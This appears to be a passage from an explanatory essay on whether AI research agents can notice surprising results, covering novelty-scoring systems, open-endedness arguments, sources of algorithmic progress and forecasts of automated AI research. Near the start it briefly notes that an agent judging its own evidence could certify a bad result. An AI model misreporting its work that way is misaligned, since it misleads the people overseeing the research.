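The records do contain real reversals. The agent gave a textbook explanation based on the electrons of certain metals a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 in light of the evidence. A refined version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. But the agent never overturned a hypothesis it had initially rated above 0.7. Either its high confidence was justified, or it didn't test those hypotheses hard enough, as Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge. The agent also judges its own evidence, so a careless agent could certify a bad result.

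The study shows that the protocol makes an agent's reasoning easier to follow, but the researchers didn't compare the two agents' conclusions, so it doesn't show whether the answers are better. The benefit also depends on the model. GPT-5.5 proposed about 15 hypotheses per run and settled all of them, while GPT-4.1 proposed four, and in one run it did the calculations without attaching the results as evidence.

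### Checking novelty against the literature

These methods all compare a result with what an agent believed or predicted. SciLink, which Yao, Samantray and colleagues (2025) describe in *Operationalizing Serendipity*, compares it with published research instead. The system analyses microscope images and other measurements of materials, and turns its findings into short claims, including some unrelated to the experiment's purpose. For each claim, it asks a literature-searching agent something like "Has anyone observed a nitrogen vacancy in monolayer tungsten disulfide?" A second agent scores the answer from 1 (textbook knowledge) to 5 (a challenge to established theory). The scores help determine which simulations and measurements to do next.

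In three demonstrations, SciLink gave novelty scores of 2 to a pattern of missing sulphur atoms, 3 to features of a disordered graphene sheet, and 2 to structures in a thin semiconductor film. The researchers chose these cases to show how the system works, and they report no new discoveries. They also didn't measure whether it finds more than a scientist would, a test they say would take a large amount of unpublished data. The scores can be too high, because the literature agent doesn't read figures and can miss a finding that appears only in one. A low score can still save a laboratory from spending months on something already known.

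Novelty and surprise are different. The exact weight of a pebble may be new to the literature, but it conflicts with nobody's expectations. The floppy ears of rabbits injected with papain would have surprised a researcher seeing them for the first time, even if someone else had already published the effect.

### Surprise needs a record

The main objection to all of these methods is that a system can calculate surprise only from what it has already recorded. AutoDiscovery's programming agent has instructions to "print concise results which directly address the experiment", so an oddity elsewhere in the data may never reach the model whose beliefs the system measures. An experiment card has the same problem if nobody thought to measure the relevant quantity. If a grokking run stops at step 10,000, a prediction that test accuracy will stay near 1% comes true, so the surprise is zero.

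However, recording more quantities takes few extra resources. Liu's grokking loop already tracks more than 100. Storing 100 four-byte numbers at each of a million training steps takes 400 megabytes, which is trivial next to the resources needed for training. Some quantities take extra computing to measure, but a program can measure those less often.

Reading the record takes more compute. One AutoDiscovery program printed the same warning more than 66,000 times, and output like that can fill a model's context and make it behave erratically. Asking the model for its beliefs also takes many queries. At 60 answers per claim, one claim about each of 100 quantities would take 6,000 answers for every training run. It would take less compute to have an ordinary statistical program forecast each quantity and show the language model only the largest forecasting errors. The program would have to allow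 for noise, or the agent would spend its time on random variation.

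## How far AI progress depends on surprising results

Following up the oddities in a run takes time and compute, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much AI progress owes to surprises. One argument holds that it owes a great deal, and that AI systems will therefore be slow to take over AI research:

1. Some of the advances needed for much stronger AI can come only from findings that nobody planned.
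2. Agents with set goals miss such findings.
3. So agents can't automate AI research until they gain a further ability, which is to notice surprises and follow them up.

The first step depends heavily on the word "only". If planned work would have reached the same finding two years later, missing the surprise delays it by two years, and the third step doesn't follow.

### Whether discoveries can be targeted

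The best-known argument for the first step is in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), by the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. They think an ambitious goal is a poor guide to the stepping stones that lead to it. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) quotes their claim that "No prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind." Someone trying to build a personal computer in the 1800s would have needed the vacuum tube, not a better abacus. Engineers invented the vacuum tube to amplify radio signals.

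A simulation called POET produced a similar result. It trains many agents at once, each on its own terrain, gradually changes the terrains, and occasionally moves an agent to another agent's terrain. Some agents end up crossing terrain that agents trained only on that terrain never learned to cross.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave this line of thought a formal definition. A system produces a series of artefacts (here meaning products, such as designs or proofs), and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error on artefact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it is

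novel: for any t and any T after it, some later T′ has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

learnable: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

Suppose that after seeing 10 artefacts, the observer predicts the 20th with an error of 3 and the 50th with an error of 6. After 40 artefacts, the error on the 50th drops to 2. Later artefacts are harder to predict from the first 10, but they become easier to predict as the observer sees more of the series. A television showing static is not open-ended because the observer soon learns all there is to know about it. Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI must be open-ended to human observers, since by definition it does things that no human can match. They also argue that training on a fixed collection of data is unlikely to produce such a system.

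This is mainly an argument about what a superhuman AI would be like, and it doesn't show that the people building one need lucky finds along the way. Their first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, which had a set goal, to win, and kept finding moves that surprised expert Go players. The vacuum tube's inventors also had a set goal. The vacuum tube example shows that inventors need results from projects with other aims, and someone who sees the connection, but not that they need anomalies.

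In 2026, Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, gave a more easily tested version of the argument. According to Air Street Press's account of her talk, the best agents improve quickly on open research problems and then stall, while human experts given the same problems keep improving. A search that accepts only improvements stops at a local optimum, even if better solutions exist elsewhere. Raileanu proposes keeping many candidate ideas and scoring them for novelty and interest as well as performance. She has no good measure of novelty or interest, and for now lets a language model judge what people would find interesting. When AutoDiscovery used a language model in that way, human raters found the results no more interesting than those of other searches.

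### What the famous surprises changed

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that the best-known surprises matter much in practice. They examined double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. The three original papers had 7,272 citations by June 2025, but Jeffares and van der Schaar found little sign of any of these effects in applications. Attempts to find ordinary grokking in realistic settings had failed, and researchers can reliably identify a lottery ticket only after training the full network, which removes most of the saving in computation. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, has said he no longer thinks people should work on it as a research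 area.

They still think such effects are worth studying when the explanation applies more widely. To mock narrower explanations, they "explained" both double descent and grokking by counting the primes among a network's rounded parameters. This count tracked test performance in both cases but is useless for anything else. The better outcomes they list include a numerical fault in softmax, which Prieto's team found through grokking, and ideas about which weights matter, which compression research took from work on lottery tickets. One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which explanations will prove useful. They reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that funding bodies rely on such estimates all the time.

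Their critique can't show that surprises in general are unimportant, because they chose only phenomena that don't appear prominently in applications. A surprise that did change practice would have fallen outside their definition. The discoveries examined in earlier sections are a slightly fairer sample:

| Discovery | How unplanned it was | Effect on practice |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking | The first long run was an accident | Little effect on how people train large models |
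| Double descent | People took an interest after they had begun to train oversized networks | Helped explain a practice that already worked |
| In-context learning | Mostly a prediction that researchers tested | Users can give a model a new task in the prompt, without further training |
| Sentiment neuron | A surprise during analysis | No direct effect |
| Outlier features | A compression method failed | Large models run in about half the memory |

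In-context learning had by far the largest effect and was the least surprising to its discoverers. The outlier features also had a practical effect, but researchers found them because perplexity got worse, so an agent with a set goal would have run into the same problem. Indirect effects are harder to trace. Alec Radford led the work on the sentiment neuron and was first author of the GPT-1 paper a year later, and the surprise may have encouraged that project. These cases are all famous, so they can't show how often an obscure anomaly leads to something useful.

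### Where the gains came from

Another approach is to measure what made language models better and ask how much of it was discovered by accident. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which draws on more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, attributes 5 to 40% of recent gains to better algorithms and the rest to larger models and datasets. Even so, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance every eight or nine months.

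Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to break the algorithmic part down. They say a new method has a gain of f if it needs only C/f of compute to match what the old method achieves with C. Most of the changes they tested individually, such as new activation functions and optimisers, had gains below 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a total of 21.7, but all the changes combined achieved 7.9. Two other changes grew more valuable with scale, and at the compute levels of 2023 they dominate the total:

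| Change | Estimated gain | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and amount of data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

Multiplied together, these make a gain of roughly 3,360. The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply.

Neither of the two large changes looks like an accident. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better network for translation. The rebalancing corrected an earlier estimate of how to divide compute between model size and data. That estimate was wrong partly because it came from small models. But if two changes in a decade accounted for most of the progress, the next large one may be something nobody can yet specify as a goal. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend more on new architectures than on refinements.

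Their result also suggests that an agent can miss a discovery even when it pays close attention, because a method can look poor in small experiments and excellent in large ones. Suppose a method's gain, meaning the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new one needs for the same performance, is (C / 10¹⁸)^0.1, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. At 10¹⁶ operations the gain is 0.63, so the new method needs about 1.6 times as much compute as the old one, and a keep-or-revert loop discards it. At 10²² operations the gain is 2.5. An agent could discover this only by testing several sizes and looking at the trend, no matter how carefully it read each log.

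These figures rely heavily on extrapolation. Gundlach's team trained networks of at most 29 million parameters and left out improvements in data and in the training that follows pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's published training recipe with each year's public dataset, from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on every combination. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them that automated researchers could find many such data improvements by training on different datasets and comparing the results. Data may matter less for large models, as Patel and Han acknowledge, and much of the value of better recipes is that they make larger training runs possible.

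Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) concludes that AI rarely advances through "eureka!" moments. It describes most progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it sells the agents that do this work, but the measurements mostly support it. Seeing what breaks does involve noticing anomalies, though mainly ones that lower the score.

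The first step is therefore doubtful as worded. Surprising results have sometimes sped up AI research, but none of these studies identifies a major advance that planned work couldn't have reached. Several groups also found the double descent curve independently, so if one group ignores a surprising result, another may still find it.

### Noticing as part of research taste

The second step is that agents with set goals miss unplanned findings. The tests described in earlier sections show that they often do, but forecasts depend on whether this will last.

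Many forecasters treat noticing as part of research taste, the judgement researchers use where no rule gives the answer. In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them, which includes interpreting the results. They expect selection to be harder to automate, because a program can test whether code works but not whether a finding matters. In a survey of eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median answer was that a company whose staff all matched its best researcher would progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose staff all matched its median researcher. Better selection of experiments accounted for a factor of about 3.25.

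They then considered how an AI that codes better than any human might acquire the rest of a top researcher's skills:

| What is missing | Probability | Time for humans alone to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or very little | 15% | None |
| Suitable training tasks | 55% | About 2 to 5 years |
| A scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years |

One suggested training task is to predict an experiment's result before running it. That would help an agent notice anomalies but wouldn't teach it which ones matter.

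Under the forecast's assumptions, the argument from surprise might also change the timeline only a little. Suppose AI lacks the ability to notice surprising results, and giving it that ability takes a scientific advance that would require five years of human work. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that superhuman coders make research five times faster, so the advance would take one year. But if that research itself depends on noticing surprises, faster coding may help much less. They say their forecast relies heavily on intuition, and they replaced it with a new model in December 2025.

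Some of the speed they predict would make discoveries less likely. They expect AI coders to watch every experiment and stop it "as soon as it's clear that it worked or didn't work", which saves compute but would have cut short the run that revealed grokking.

There is some evidence that taste improves with general ability. Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher took a detour, and asked various models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. With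 129 cases, chance alone typically moves each figure by about four points, so the improvement is probably real. However, the test asks models what to do next, and a model could do well on it without ever spotting an odd result by itself. The rapid improvement on bluffbench's altered plots is more direct evidence, though models still missed most of the subtler faults.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found a less encouraging pattern in the ideas that agents propose. They gave agents five related papers at a time, let most of the agents search for more, and collected 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science. To measure how much the ideas and papers differed in subject, they used a text-embedding model to turn each one into a list of numbers and calculated the distance between lists.

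| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from one another | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The agents stayed close to what they had read, although their instructions asked for novelty, in one case for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Four of the five models were small open ones with 8 to 35 billion parameters, but the most capable model, GPT-5.4, produced the most tightly clustered ideas and stayed closest to its starting papers. That counts against the idea that originality simply grows with ability. Distance from the starting papers also varied with the scaffold, averaging 0.265 when a model answered in a single step and 0.382 when several agents discussed the idea.

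The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Many people wrote the human papers, and those in the last two rows came out later than anything the agents could look up. More importantly, the agents ran no experiments, so they never saw the kind of odd result that often leads a researcher in an unusual direction.

### More runs, more readers

Even if agents remain worse than people at noticing anomalies, the third step may not follow, because agents can run far more experiments. Suppose 1% of runs contain a real anomaly, and that people and agents both raise a false alarm on 0.5% of the others:

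| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Real anomalies in those runs | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share registered | 30% | 1% |
| Real anomalies registered | 3 | 10 |
| False alarms | 5 | 495 |

The agents notice more than three times as many real anomalies as the people do, but they miss 990 others. Only 2% of the results they flag are real anomalies, compared with 38% for the people. Someone has to check the agents' 505 flagged results, although agents could do much of this by rerunning the experiments.

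Three of the assumptions favour the agents. The first is that their runs are as varied as the people's. Agents in keep-or-revert loops tend to try small variations on one idea, and if fewer than 0.3% of their runs contained an anomaly, they would find fewer anomalies than the people. The second is that misses are independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland warn that copies of one model may share blind spots, in which case 100,000 runs could produce the same kind of anomaly a thousand times without any copy noticing. Using several models would reduce this risk.

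The third assumption is that compute is available for 100 times as many runs. With a fixed budget, each run would have to be 100 times smaller, and some effects appear only at scale. The outlier features, for example, spread to every layer only in larger models, so a thousand experiments on tiny models would have revealed little about the problems they cause. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the same difficulty for the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone. If the main gains come from a few methods whose benefits appear at large scale, progress will need more compute however good the automated researchers are. Epoch AI calls the evidence for this shaky, and thinks automated researchers might find ways around the need for more compute.

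People can also read what the agents produce. When the agent trained a model on the style of harmful answers, its own reviewing agent dismissed the result, but a human researcher saw that it was surprising. This works only if agents record oddities and pass them on. Hughes and colleagues argue that a controllable open-ended system must, among other things, "actively raise unexpected and possibly important artifacts to the user's attention". At ten minutes each, a person could review the 505 alarms in about 84 hours, far less time than it would take to run 100,000 experiments by hand.

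A company could therefore speed up its research a great deal while still relying mostly on people to notice surprising results. Agents would need that ability only if the company wanted to remove people from the research altogether, or if the agents produced surprising results faster than people could read them.

### How far posed problems go

Agents can also make a lot of progress without noticing anything unplanned, because people have already posed so many problems. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten open problems, which an internal model found using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems, and withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*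 (2026). It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or advanced roughly 9% of them.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to this. Mathematicians have long kept lists of open problems, and a program can check a formal proof without running any experiments. AI research also has problems stated in advance, and some are just as easy to score. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

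A posed problem can even lead to an unplanned finding if it is broad enough. Before anyone knew of grokking, somebody could have asked an agent what happens when a network trains a thousand times longer than usual, without knowing to ask about grokking itself. An agent with enough compute could work through many such questions.
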